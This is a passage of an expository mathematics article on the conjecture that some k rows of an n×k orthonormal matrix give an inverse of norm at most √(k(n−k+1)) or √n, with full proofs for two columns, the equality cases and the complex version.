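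Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Iteris*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample they found using an AI research system of the same name. They verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. For any chosen power of k, they construct matrices on which pivoted QR exceeds √(k(n − k + 1)) by more than that power. This happens even when every row is nearly average in length or shorter, so unusually long rows are not the cause.

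The construction starts with the block that pivoted QR will select, a triangular matrix whose rows overlap slightly. The overlaps don't stop pivoted QR from selecting these rows, because it checks only the length of the next component. But inverting a triangular matrix means solving for one unknown after another, and Chen and colleagues choose the signs so that the small contributions from the overlaps reinforce each other and grow exponentially with k. They then add many rows to make the columns orthonormal, keeping each one too short for the algorithm to pick. The idea came from a failed attempt to prove the conjecture. Iteris had found encouraging evidence for one and two columns, but its attempt at three revealed an interaction between rows that could be used to build a counterexample.

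LU with partial pivoting is equivalent to the discrete empirical interpolation method (DEIM), which Chaturantabut and Sorensen introduced in 2010 and which Sorensen and Embree later used to choose rows and columns. It takes little computation, but its worst-case error also grows exponentially.

Bischof–Stewart pivoting goes back to 1990, yet the proof that it performs well on orthonormal columns is recent. Damle gives a short one. Let S be the sum of 1/σ² over the singular values of the rows chosen so far. For two columns, the argument runs as follows:

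1. The average squared length of a row is 2/n, so the longest row has at least that squared length. After the first step, S ≤ n/2.
2. Each candidate for the second row would increase S by some fraction. The smallest of several fractions is never larger than the sum of their numerators divided by the sum of their denominators, which here is n − 2 + S.
3. After the second step, S is therefore at most n/2 + (n − 2) + n/2 = 2n − 2.
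4. No singular value of the block exceeds 1, so each of the two terms in S is at least 1. The larger term is then at most 2n − 3, and ‖U_I⁻¹‖ ≤ √(2n − 3).

The same steps for k columns give S ≤ k(n − k + 1) and the bound in the table. Osinsky had earlier proved this bound for a related algorithm. Damle suggests that Bischof–Stewart pivoting may have stayed obscure because it too fails on some notorious matrices, and its advantage appears in theory only when the input is orthonormal. The method takes little more computation than ordinary pivoted QR, and Damle's randomized version keeps the guarantee and runs up to a hundred times faster than the deterministic one.

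So a program can already match the worst-case guarantee of the maximum volume with modest computation. None of these four methods guarantees √n, even for two columns. A proof of the conjecture for larger k would show that better rows exist, but someone would still need a way to find them.

### Which cases are settled

Apart from k = 1, the easiest case is k = n − 1, which follows from a duality between k and n − k. Appending n − k suitable columns V to U gives a square matrix with orthonormal columns, so its rows are orthonormal too. Let I be a set of k rows and J the remaining n − k rows.

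1. For any x of length 1, Ux has length 1, so ‖U_I x‖² + ‖U_J x‖² = 1. The length of U_I x is smallest where that of U_J x is largest. The smallest singular value of U_I, squared, is therefore 1 − ‖U_J‖².
2. The rows of the square matrix that belong to J are orthonormal, so for any y of length 1, ‖U_Jᵀy‖² + ‖V_Jᵀy‖² = 1. By the same reasoning, the smallest singular value of V_J, squared, is also 1 − ‖U_J‖².
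3. U_I and V_J therefore have the same smallest singular value.

Choosing which rows to keep from U is the same problem as choosing which rows to keep from V, because the rows left out of U are the ones kept from V. So t(k, n) = t(n − k, n). If k = n − 1, V is a single column, and the solution is to leave out of U the row where V's entry is largest.

These were the only settled cases for more than 25 years. In *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses* (2023), Nesterenko described the conjecture as open for every k from 2 to n − 2 and proved it for n = 4 and k = 2. In April 2026, Sengupta and Pautov settled k = 2 for all n. Sun points out that, by duality, their theorem also settles k = n − 2, which their paper does not mention. This case is of no use for compression, because k is too close to n to save space in a layer of realistic size.

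According to Sun, the conjecture was still open as of November 2026 for every k from 3 to n − 3. The smallest open case is a matrix with six rows and three columns. Such a matrix has 20 blocks of three rows, and the conjecture would guarantee that at least one has an inverse with norm at most √6, about 2.45. Xu's method guarantees a norm of at most 2.98. A single 6 × 3 matrix with no block that meets the √6 bound would disprove the conjecture.

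Nesterenko reports that numerical experiments support the conjecture. Such experiments are some evidence in a case as small as 6 × 3, but for 128 columns they sample only a tiny fraction of the possible matrices, and the worst ones may be very unusual. Another reason for caution is that the same statement is false for complex matrices. Any general proof must therefore use the fact that the entries are real, which none of the averaging arguments above does.

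Sun also explored larger k with AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The resulting paper proves nothing new for three columns, but its main idea, a way to eliminate rows one at a time, emerged while Google's Gemini was working on that case. Sun then recognized that the idea gave a short proof for two columns.

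## The proof for matrices with two columns

Sengupta and Pautov's proof for two columns is short enough to check by hand. It uses induction on the number of rows, n. The theorem is easy to prove for three rows, and the main step is to show that if it holds for n − 1 rows, it also holds for n, which takes two cases. If one of the rows is short, deleting it leaves a smaller matrix to which the theorem already applies. If all the rows are longer, a proof by contradiction shows that a suitable pair of rows exists.

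Let U be the matrix and uᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) its i-th row. The inner product of two rows is uᵢ · uⱼ = xᵢxⱼ + yᵢyⱼ, and the squared length of a row is |uᵢ|² = uᵢ · uᵢ. The squared lengths of the rows add up to 2 because each of the two columns has length 1. The theorem requires a pair of rows whose block has a smallest singular value of at least 1/√n, so the square of that value must be at least 1/n.

The proof also uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. A symmetric n × n matrix has n real eigenvalues, counting repetitions, with eigenvectors at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The squared singular values of the block formed by rows uᵢ and uⱼ are the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (|uᵢ|², uᵢ · uⱼ) and (uᵢ · uⱼ,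 |uⱼ|²).

### Three rows

This is the case k = n − 1, which follows from the duality between k and n − k. Let v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) be a vector of length 1 at right angles to both columns of U. Leaving out row l gives a pair of rows whose smallest singular value is |vₗ|. The squares of v's entries add up to 1, so at least one square is 1/3 or more, and leaving out the corresponding row gives the required pair.

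The step below also goes from three rows to four, so the induction doesn't need Nesterenko's separate proof for four rows in the 2023 version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*.

### Case A: one row is short

Suppose some row has squared length b² ≤ 1/n, where 1/n is half the average of 2/n. We can put this row first and rotate the coordinates so that it becomes (b, 0). The rotation preserves the lengths of all the rows and the angles between them, so every block keeps its singular values and the columns stay orthonormal.

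1. Delete the first row. It contributed b² to the squared length of the first column, and nothing to the second column or to the inner product of the two columns. The shortened columns are therefore still at right angles, with squared lengths 1 − b² and 1.
2. Multiply the first column by 1/√(1 − b²). The remaining n − 1 rows now form a matrix with orthonormal columns.
3. By the induction hypothesis, two of these rows form a block whose smallest squared singular value is at least 1/(n − 1).
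4. Undo the rescaling by multiplying the first column by √(1 − b²). This has the same effect as shrinking the first component of a vector by that factor before applying the block. The vector's length falls by at most the same factor, so the smallest squared singular value of the original block is at least (1 − b²)/(n − 1).

Since b² ≤ 1/n, this is at least (1 − 1/n)/(n − 1) = 1/n, as required.

Going from n − 1 rows to n lowers the required value by a factor of (n − 1)/n, and the rescaling can lose exactly that factor when b² = 1/n. The step would therefore fail if the definition of a short row included longer rows.

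For example, the matrix with rows (½, 0), (√½, 0), (√⅛, √½) and (−√⅛, √½) has orthonormal columns, and its first row has squared length 1/4. Deleting that row and rescaling leaves three rows of squared length 2/3, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees to the horizontal axis. Each pair of these rows has a smallest squared singular value of 1/3. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this value by the full factor of 3/4 for the last two rows, which reduces it to 1/4. For the second and third rows of the original matrix, it falls only to about 0.305. In the 2026 version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, which is about the equality case, Nesterenko proved that Case A always leaves some pair with a value strictly above 1/n.

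### Squaring the rows

Now suppose that every row has squared length greater than 1/n. This is Case B, and the task is to find two different rows with

(uᵢ · uⱼ)² ≤ (|uᵢ|² − 1/n)(|uⱼ|² − 1/n).

The inequality limits how close to parallel two rows of given lengths can be. The last step of the proof shows that a pair of rows satisfying the inequality has the required singular value.

The inner product appears only as a square, which suggests replacing the rows by something that depends on them quadratically. Sengupta and Pautov map each row (x, y) to the vector

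w = (x² − y², 2xy).

This map squares the complex number x + iy, so it squares the length, giving |wᵢ| = |uᵢ|², and doubles the angle to the horizontal axis. A row and its negative have the same w, which causes no trouble because changing the sign of a row doesn't affect the singular values of any block. Perpendicular rows have w's that point in opposite directions.

The conditions on U become simple in terms of the w's. Their first components add up to Σx² − Σy² = 1 − 1 = 0, because both columns have length 1. Their second components add up to 2Σxy = 0, because the columns are at right angles. So the w's sum to zero, and their lengths sum to 2.

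This map was already known in frame theory. A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space and may contain more vectors than a basis. Copenhaver, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Diagram vectors and Tight Frame Scaling in Finite Dimensions*, call w the diagram vector of u. A frame is tight if it has a reconstruction formula like that of an orthonormal basis. Vectors in the plane, not all zero, form a tight frame exactly when their diagram vectors sum to zero.

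There is also a geometric way to picture the problem. Vectors that sum to zero form a closed polygon when laid end to end, and here the polygon has n sides and perimeter 2. Nesterenko used this polygon in the 2024 version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses* to restate the conjecture for two columns. The smallest squared singular value of the block formed by rows i and j is

(|wᵢ| + |wⱼ| − |wᵢ + wⱼ|) / 2.

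We can check this formula using the two eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Their sum is the trace, |wᵢ| + |wⱼ|, and their difference is |wᵢ + wⱼ|, so the smaller eigenvalue is (|wᵢ| + |wⱼ| − |wᵢ + wⱼ|)/2.

If the sides wᵢ and wⱼ are neighbours in the polygon, replacing them with the single side wᵢ + wⱼ cuts off a corner and shortens the perimeter by |wᵢ| + |wⱼ| − |wᵢ + wⱼ|. The sides can be arranged in any order, so any two can be neighbours. The theorem is therefore equivalent to saying that every closed polygon with n sides and perimeter 2 has two sides whose replacement by their sum shortens the perimeter by at least 2/n.

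This is obvious for a triangle. Replacing two sides leaves the third side traversed back and forth, so the saving is 2 minus twice the third side. If the third side is the shortest, its length is at most 2/3, so the saving is at least 2/3. Nesterenko had conjectured the statement for polygons with more than four sides, and the 2026 theorem proved it.

### Rewriting the inequality

The angle between wᵢ and wⱼ is twice the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ. The identity cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ therefore gives

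(uᵢ · uⱼ)² = ½ |wᵢ||wⱼ| + ½ wᵢ · wⱼ.

Substituting this into the inequality for the pair, writing |wᵢ| for |uᵢ|² and multiplying by 2 gives

|wᵢ||wⱼ| + wᵢ · wⱼ ≤ 2|wᵢ||wⱼ| − (2/n)(|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|) + 2/n².

Now subtract |wᵢ||wⱼ| from both sides and add 2/n². The right side becomes the product (|wᵢ| − 2/n)(|wⱼ| − 2/n). Let zᵢ = |wᵢ| − 2/n, which is the amount by which the squared length of row i exceeds the average. The inequality is then

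wᵢ · wⱼ − zᵢzⱼ + 2/n² ≤ 0.

The lengths |wᵢ| add up to 2, so the n numbers zᵢ add up to zero. The vectors wᵢ also add up to zero, and the contradiction depends on both sums being zero.

### Case B: all the rows are longer

Let M be the n × n matrix whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the left side of the last inequality. Suppose that no pair of different rows satisfies the inequality, so that every entry of M off the diagonal is positive. The diagonal entries are

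Mᵢᵢ = |wᵢ|² − (|wᵢ| − 2/n)² + 2/n² = (4/n)|wᵢ| − 2/n².

In Case B, |wᵢ| is greater than 1/n, so these entries are also positive. The diagonal needs this separate check because a row paired with itself does not form a usable block.

Let G be the matrix M without the constant 2/n², so Gᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ − zᵢzⱼ. Let W be the n × 2 matrix whose rows are the vectors wᵢ, and let z be the column vector with entries zᵢ. Then G = WWᵀ − zzᵀ. The next step is to compare the eigenvalues of G and M.

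1. G has at most two positive eigenvalues. If it had three, vᵀGv would be positive for every nonzero combination v of their eigenvectors. But the condition Wᵀv = 0 consists of only two equations, so some nonzero combination of three vectors satisfies it. For that v, vᵀGv = −(zᵀv)², which is not positive.
2. The trace of G is 4/n. Each diagonal entry is (4/n)|wᵢ| − 4/n², and adding up n of them gives 8/n − 4/n.
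3. The largest eigenvalue of G, called λ here, is at least 2/n. The eigenvalues add up to 4/n, and at most two of them are positive.
4. Each row of G adds up to zero, because the wᵢ and the zᵢ do. Each row of M therefore adds up to n · 2/n² = 2/n, and the vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 2/n.
5. Let v be an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 0, so v is at right angles to it and the entries of v add up to zero. Adding the same constant to every entry of G then doesn't change its product with v. So v is also an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ.

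M therefore has an eigenvector with only positive entries and eigenvalue 2/n, and a second eigenvector at right angles to it with eigenvalue λ of at least 2/n. This contradicts the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to square matrices with only positive entries. Such a matrix has one positive eigenvalue that is strictly larger in absolute value than all the others. The eigenvectors for this eigenvalue are all multiples of a single vector with positive entries, and no other eigenvalue has an eigenvector with only positive entries. The largest eigenvalue of M must therefore be 2/n, and since the second eigenvector is not a multiple of the first, λ would have to be smaller than 2/n.

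The contradiction also follows without the general theorem, because the entries in each row of M are positive and add up to 2/n. Let vᵢ be the largest entry of v. It is positive, since the entries of v add up to zero and are not all zero. The i-th entry of Mv is 2/n times a weighted average of the entries of v, with positive weights. Some of those entries are smaller than vᵢ, so the average is too. But the i-th entry of Mv is also λvᵢ. Hence λvᵢ < (2/n)vᵢ, and dividing by vᵢ gives λ < 2/n, a contradiction.

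### From the inequality to the singular value

At least one pair of different rows must therefore satisfy the inequality. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ be the eigenvalues of the pair's Gram matrix. They are the roots of its characteristic polynomial,

p(t) = (|uᵢ|² − t)(|uⱼ|² − t) − (uᵢ · uⱼ)² = (μ₁ − t)(μ₂ − t).

The inequality in its original form is p(1/n) ≥ 0, so the product (μ₁ − 1/n)(μ₂ − 1/n) is not negative. In Case B both rows have squared length greater than 1/n, so μ₁ + μ₂ > 2/n and the larger eigenvalue μ₁ exceeds 1/n. If μ₂ were below 1/n, the product would be negative, so μ₂ ≥ 1/n. The smallest singular value of the block is √μ₂ ≥ 1/√n, which completes the induction.

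This last step is also why the proof has to treat short rows separately. Two rows of zeros satisfy the inequality, with 0 on the left and 1/n² on the right, but their block has no inverse. For rows that short, p(1/n) can be positive because both eigenvalues are below 1/n.

### An example that attains the bound

The bound cannot be lowered for n = 4, because a four-row matrix attains it. This matrix is one of the equality cases in Nesterenko's 2026 version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, and its rows are (√⅜, 0) twice, (√⅛, √½) and (√⅛, −√½). The squared entries are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8 in the first column and 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 in the second, and each set adds up to 1. The products of corresponding entries in the two columns add up to 0, so the columns are orthonormal. Every row has a squared length above 1/4, so none is short.

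| Row | Squared length | w | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | (3/8, 0) | −1/8 |
| 2 | 3/8 | (3/8, 0) | −1/8 |
| 3 | 5/8 | (−3/8, 1/2) | 1/8 |
| 4 | 5/8 | (−3/8, −1/2) | 1/8 |

The w's add up to zero, as they should. For rows 1 and 3, w₁ · w₃ = −9/64, −z₁z₃ = 1/64 and 2/n² = 8/64, which add up to 0. For rows 3 and 4, the same three terms are −7/64, −1/64 and 8/64, which again add up to 0. The complete matrix M has rows (¼, ¼, 0, 0), (¼, ¼, 0, 0), (0, 0, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 0, ½).

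The only positive entry off the diagonal belongs to rows 1 and 2, which are identical and form a block with no inverse. For every other pair the entry is exactly 0, so p(1/4) = 0 and 1/4 is one of the two squared singular values. The Gram matrices confirm this:

| Rows | Trace | Determinant | Squared singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 and 0 |
| 1 or 2, with 3 or 4 | 1 | 3/16 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
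| 3 and 4 | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1 and 1/4 |

Every invertible pair therefore has smallest singular value ½, and its inverse has spectral norm 2 = √4. The eigenvalues of M are ½, ½, ½ and 0. The largest eigenvalue, 2/n = ½, could occur only once if every entry of M were positive, but the zeros in M allow it to occur three times.

The same pattern works for larger n, using n − 2 copies of the row (√((n − 1)/(n(n − 2))), 0) and the two rows (√(1/(2n)), √½) and (√(1/(2n)), −√½). Each pair of rows either has no inverse or has one with norm exactly √n. For n = 4,096, the matrix has 4,094 identical rows whose squared length is about 0.02 percent above the limit for a short row, and the best possible norm is 64. Other matrices whose rows are divided differently into three groups also attain the bound.

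### Why the proof doesn't locate the pair

Sun points out that the proof shows only that a suitable pair exists. The difficulty is in Case B, where the contradiction shows that some off-diagonal entry of M is zero or negative, but not which one. A program can try all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but doubling the number of rows then roughly quadruples the work. In practice this is a mild problem for two columns, since each check takes only a few operations and a computer can check every pair from 4,096 rows in well under a second.

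The direct check with weighted averages does narrow the search. Let vᵢ again be the largest entry of the eigenvector v, but drop the assumption that M has only positive entries. Since row i of M adds up to 2/n and Mv = λv,

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) = (2/n − λ)vᵢ ≤ 0.

None of the differences vᵢ − vⱼ is negative, and at least one is positive. So Mᵢⱼ must be zero or negative for some j other than i, which means row i has a suitable partner. Once a program has computed v, it only needs to compare row i with the other n − 1 rows.

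But it first has to remove the short rows. Each removal rescales the remaining rows and slightly raises the limit, so new rows may become short. Removing them one at a time can again take a number of operations proportional to n². Sun's later proof eliminates rows differently and does lead to a fast procedure.

### Where the proof needs two columns

Case A works for any number of columns k. One can rotate a short row onto the first axis, delete it and rescale the first column, and the calculation again ends at 1/n. So if the conjecture is false for some k, every row of the counterexample with the fewest rows has squared length greater than 1/n. This condition excludes relatively few matrices when k is large, because the average squared length of a row is k/n.

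Case B is harder to extend to more columns. For two columns, the condition that U has orthonormal columns leaves the w's in a plane, so WWᵀ has at most two positive eigenvalues. For k columns, the corresponding vector records all the products of two entries of a row, apart from the row's overall length, which takes k(k + 1)/2 − 1 independent numbers. That is 2 for two columns, 5 for three and 8,255 for 128. Copenhaver and colleagues define diagram vectors in higher dimensions with k(k − 1) components, some of which depend on the others. These still sum to zero exactly for tight frames, but they lose much of the simple geometry of the plane. For example, most vectors in higher dimensions are not the diagram vector of any row, while every vector in the plane is.

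The extra dimensions weaken the trace argument. For real matrices with two columns, two positive eigenvalues share a trace of 4/n, so one of them is at least 2/n, which is just enough to contradict the Perron–Frobenius theorem. If three shared the same trace, the largest might be only 4/(3n), and there would be no contradiction. Nesterenko shows in the complex version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses* that this happens for complex matrices with two columns, whose squared rows lie in three-dimensional space. The argument has to fail there because the √n bound is false for those matrices.

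With three real columns, a block consists of three rows, which creates a further obstacle. Its determinant involves the product (uᵢ · uⱼ)(uⱼ · uₗ)(uₗ · uᵢ), so a condition on the block depends on three rows at once and can no longer be recorded in a matrix with one entry for each pair of rows. The final step would also need more information, because for a 3 × 3 Gram matrix the product (μ₁ − 1/n)(μ₂ − 1/n)(μ₃ − 1/n) can be positive even when two of the eigenvalues are below 1/n.

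## Matrices that attain the bound, and the complex case

Many matrices, including the four-row example and its extension to n rows, have a best pair of rows whose inverse has norm exactly √n. Nesterenko described all such matrices in the 2026 version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, which covers the equality case and came out in the same month as Sengupta and Pautov's proof.

### Three groups of rows

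A matrix with n rows and two orthonormal columns attains the bound exactly when its squared rows wᵢ fall into three groups of identical vectors. If the groups contain p, q and r rows, with p + q + r = n, the vectors in them have lengths

1/(2n) + 1/(2p), 1/(2n) + 1/(2q) and 1/(2n) + 1/(2r).

Two rows have the same w only if they are equal or negatives of each other, so such a matrix has just three different rows, ignoring sign. The four-row example has groups of 2, 1 and 1 rows, which gives the lengths 3/8, 5/8 and 5/8.

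For six rows in groups of 2, 2 and 2, every w has length 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3. Three vectors of equal length add up to zero only if they are 120 degrees apart. Squaring a row doubles its angle, so the rows themselves can lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

- (1/√3, 0), twice
- (1/(2√3), ½), twice
- (−1/(2√3), ½), twice

Three of the 15 pairs of rows consist of two identical rows and have no inverse. In each of the other 12, both rows have squared length 1/3 and their inner product is 1/6 or −1/6. The squared singular values are therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 and 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, and the inverse has norm √6, about 2.45.

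This matrix is bad because its rows are clustered. If the six rows keep their length but lie 30 degrees apart, the columns are still orthonormal, and some pairs of rows are perpendicular. Both squared singular values of such a pair are 1/3, so the norm of its inverse is only √3, about 1.73.

Each split of n into three groups gives one equality matrix, if we ignore rotations, reflections, the order of the rows and their signs. With 4,096 rows there are about 1.4 million splits. But choosing a two-dimensional subspace of 4,096-dimensional space takes 8,188 continuous parameters, so the equality matrices are still a vanishingly small set. A matrix from real data will almost never attain the bound exactly, though it may come close.

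### Why equality forces three groups

The criterion comes from following the existence proof and asking when each of its inequalities can be an equality.

Case A, with a short row, never gives equality. Suppose no pair ends up above 1/n. Then the n − 1 rows left after the deletion must attain their own bound, so by induction they form three groups. Taking one row from each group gives three equally good pairs. When the rescaling is undone, a pair loses the full factor only if the rescaled axis is the direction its block shrinks most. That direction depends on wᵢ + wⱼ, and the three sums do not all lie on one line. At least one pair therefore loses less than the full factor and ends up above 1/n, a contradiction.

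In Case B, the entry Mᵢⱼ of the matrix M is negative when rows i and j do better than the bound and zero when they attain it. If the best pair only attains the bound, M has no negative entries.

1. Each row of M adds up to 2/n. Since no entry is negative, no eigenvalue of M can exceed 2/n.
2. The matrix G, which is M without the constant 2/n², has at most two positive eigenvalues and trace 4/n. Neither of the two can exceed 2/n, so both equal 2/n and all the others are zero.
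3. M has these same two eigenvalues and a third one of 2/n, which belongs to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Its remaining eigenvalues are zero.
4. Reorder the rows so that M splits into as many separate blocks along the diagonal as possible. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the largest eigenvalue of such a block occurs only once. M has 2/n three times, so it consists of exactly three blocks, each of rank 1.
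5. The rows of a block with p rows also add up to 2/n, so every entry in it is 2/(pn).
6. The diagonal entries of M are (4/n)|wᵢ| − 2/n². Setting this equal to 2/(pn) gives |wᵢ| = 1/(2n) + 1/(2p).
7. Two w's in the same block have the same length, and their entry in M equals the diagonal one. This is possible only if they also have the same direction.

For the six-row matrix, M has three 2 × 2 blocks whose entries are all 1/6, and zeros everywhere else.

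### The shape of the worst polygons

In the polygon version of the theorem, the w's are the sides of a closed polygon with perimeter 2, and two sides can always be replaced with their sum so that the perimeter shrinks by at least 2/n. By the equality criterion, the polygons in which no such replacement shortens the perimeter by more than 2/n are triangles, once parallel sides are placed next to each other, with one side cut into p equal pieces, another into q and the third into r. The sides of the triangle have lengths (n + p)/(2n), (n + q)/(2n) and (n + r)/(2n).

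| Groups for n = 6 | Lengths of the pieces | Sides of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 5/24, 7/12, 7/12 | 5/6, 7/12, 7/12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/4, 1/3, 7/12 | 3/4, 2/3, 7/12 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

Triangles are the worst case, which is easiest to see when all n sides of the polygon have the same length, 2/n. Two such sides save more the closer they come to pointing in opposite directions: nothing if they are parallel, 2/n if they are 120 degrees apart and 4/n if they are opposite. A polygon in which every pair saves little therefore can't have large angles between its sides. But any closed polygon in the plane has two sides whose directions differ by at least 120 degrees, since otherwise its sides could not add up to zero. This proves the theorem for matrices whose rows are all equally long. The largest angle is exactly 120 degrees only when the sides point in three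 evenly spaced directions, which gives the equilateral triangle. A square, by comparison, has opposite sides, which save 4/n.

The induction and the matrix M are needed when the sides have unequal lengths, because the saving then depends on lengths as well as angles. With 4,096 rows in groups of 4,094, 1 and 1, the triangle is almost flat. Two of its sides are slightly longer than ½ and point in nearly the same direction, so replacing them saves little despite their length. The third side points back the other way and is divided into 4,094 tiny pieces. Each piece points nearly opposite to a long side, but combining the two can save at most twice the length of the piece. Both kinds of shortcut save exactly 2/4,096.

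### More than two columns

Matrices that attain √n exist for every number of columns, so the conjectured bound could not be any lower. Nesterenko constructed them in *About subspaces the most deviating from the coordinate ones* (2025), after a numerical search. The search covered every k and n with n at most 9. In each case the goal was to find the matrix whose best block has an inverse with the largest possible norm, and that norm was always √n. This supports the conjecture for small matrices, although a numerical search can miss the worst case.

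Nesterenko also counted how many essentially different worst matrices the search found for each n and k. The numbers matched an entry in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* that counts structures related to series-parallel networks, which suggested how to build the matrices. (For two columns the counts agree with the three-group criterion up to eight rows. For nine rows the table has 6, although there are seven ways to split nine into three groups, so it seems to lack one.)

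A series-parallel network is built from two resistors connecting the same two points by replacing a resistor with two in series or two in parallel, any number of times. A network with k + 1 points and n resistors gives an n × k matrix U with one row for each resistor. Each vector x of length 1 corresponds to a choice of voltages at the points, and the squared entries of Ux are the shares of the total power that the resistors dissipate.

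Choosing k rows means choosing k resistors. Their block has an inverse exactly when the resistors form a spanning tree, meaning that they connect all the points without forming a loop. The conjecture is then that some spanning tree dissipates at least 1/n of the power, whatever the voltages.

Nesterenko proved this for every series-parallel network, with any positive conductances and any k. Each network also has exactly one set of conductances, up to a common factor, for which no spanning tree guarantees more than 1/n, and with those conductances every spanning tree guarantees exactly 1/n. When k = 2, the network is a triangle with p, q and r parallel resistors along its sides, and the resistors on each side correspond to one of the three groups of rows.

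This result covers only special matrices, even for three columns. The smallest network it doesn't cover has four points, with a resistor between each pair. This network gives a 6 × 3 matrix, the smallest size for which the conjecture is open. If the resistors are equal, the matrix satisfies the conjecture, because the three resistors that meet at one point form a block whose inverse has norm 2, below the bound of √6. But this calculation doesn't cover unequal resistors, and most 6 × 3 matrices don't come from a network.

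### Complex matrices

The conjecture can also be stated for complex matrices if "orthonormal" is defined using complex conjugates. This complex version is false, even for matrices with four rows and two columns.

The reason is visible in the polygons. The counterpart of squaring a row is the Hopf map, which turns a row (u, v) of two complex numbers into a vector w with three real components:

w = (ūv + uv̄, i(ūv − uv̄), |u|² − |v|²),

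where the bar stands for the complex conjugate. The length of w is again the squared length of the row, the w's again add up to zero, and the smallest squared singular value of a pair is still half of what its shortcut saves. But the polygon now lies in three-dimensional space, where the sides have more room to avoid each other. Four directions from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners add up to zero, and any two of them are only 109.5 degrees apart. If all sides have length 2/n and take these four directions equally often, the best shortcut saves 2α/n, where

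α = 2 − 2/√3 ≈ 0.845.

For n = 4, one matrix of this kind has the rows (1/√2, 0), (1/√6, 1/√3), (1/√6, ω/√3) and (1/√6, ω²/√3), where ω = (−1 + i√3)/2 is a cube root of 1. Each of its six 2 × 2 blocks has squared singular values of about 0.789 and 0.211. The inverse of each block therefore has a norm of about 2.18, which exceeds the bound of 2 for real matrices. Nesterenko gave an equivalent counterexample in the 2024 version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*.

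In the complex version of *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, from April 2026, Nesterenko proved that every complex matrix with n rows and two orthonormal columns has two rows forming a submatrix whose inverse has norm at most √(n/α), or about 1.09√n. The worst case is a regular tetrahedron. A matrix attains the bound only if n is divisible by 4 and its w's form four equal groups pointing to the tetrahedron's corners.

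The proof for complex matrices has the same two cases as the proof for real ones, with α/n in place of 1/n. The trace argument is too weak in three dimensions, so Case B needs a new lemma, which Nesterenko proved with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The lemma's proof uses the numbers Pᵢⱼ = |wᵢ||wⱼ| − wᵢ · wⱼ, which are never negative. Let F be the sum of all the Pᵢⱼ², and R the sum of the squared lengths |wᵢ|².

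1. If no pair of rows were good enough, then Pᵢⱼ < (2α/n)(|wᵢ| + |wⱼ| − α/n) for all i and j.
2. Multiply both sides by Pᵢⱼ and add over all i and j. Since each row of the matrix P adds up to 2|wᵢ|, this gives F < (8α/n)(R − α/n).
3. The diagonal of P is zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. At most three of them are negative, because the w's lie in three dimensions. Three numbers with a given sum cannot all be small, and this leads to F ≥ 8R/n − 32/(3n²).
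4. The lengths |wᵢ| add up to 2, so R is at least 4/n. If α² − 4α + 8/3 = 0, the lower bound on F exceeds the upper one by 8(1 − α)(R − 4/n)/n, which is not negative. This is a contradiction. The smaller solution of the equation is 2 − 2/√3.

The same calculation works in the plane. P then has at most two negative eigenvalues, and the equation becomes α² − 4α + 3 = 0. Its smaller solution is 1, which gives the real bound √n again. The calculation also explains why the equality cases differ. For α = 1, the difference in step 4 is zero for every R, so the rows of a real equality matrix can have different lengths. For α < 1, equality requires R = 4/n, so all the rows have the same length.

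If n is not divisible by 4, the exact limit for complex matrices is known only for n = 3, where it is √3, as in the real case, because a triangle always lies in a plane. Nesterenko's 2024 experiments suggest that the worst matrices still have four groups, as equal in size as possible. The uncertainty is small for large n. For example, adding a row of zeros creates no new invertible blocks, so the limit for 4,099 rows is at least the limit for 4,096, and the values of √(n/α) for these two sizes differ by less than 0.04 percent.

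The duality between k and n − k holds for complex matrices too, so the bound √(n/α) also applies when k = n − 2. For k from 3 to n − 3, the maximum-volume guarantee √(k(n − k) + 1) still holds, since the same proof works for complex matrices.

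## Finding the two rows quickly

Sengupta and Pautov's proof by contradiction shows that a suitable pair of rows exists but doesn't show how to find it. In November 2026, Sun, of the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics of Complex Technical Systems, published a different proof that gives a way to find one. A program based on this proof reads the rows once, in order, and holds at most four in memory at a time.

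### A version of the theorem with weights

Sun's theorem is more general than Sengupta and Pautov's. Give each row r of U a weight wᵣ between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then some two rows i and j form an invertible block U_I with

‖U_I⁻¹ D‖ ≤ 1,

where D is the diagonal matrix with entries √wᵢ and √wⱼ. If all n weights are 1/n, then D is the identity divided by √n, and the inequality becomes ‖U_I⁻¹‖ ≤ √n.

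The proof rescales each row to aᵣ = uᵣ/√wᵣ. The weighted inequality means that the block formed by aᵢ and aⱼ never shortens a vector. For a = (x, y), let aaᵀ be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (x², xy) and (xy, y²). Since wᵣaᵣaᵣᵀ = uᵣuᵣᵀ, the sum of wᵣaᵣaᵣᵀ over all rows is UᵀU, which is the identity.

Proving the equal-weights case requires the general version, because the remaining rows have to make up for each row that the proof removes. When Sengupta and Pautov delete a short row, they rescale a whole column, which changes the lengths and angles of the remaining rows. Sun changes only the weights and leaves the rescaled rows unchanged.

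### Removing a row

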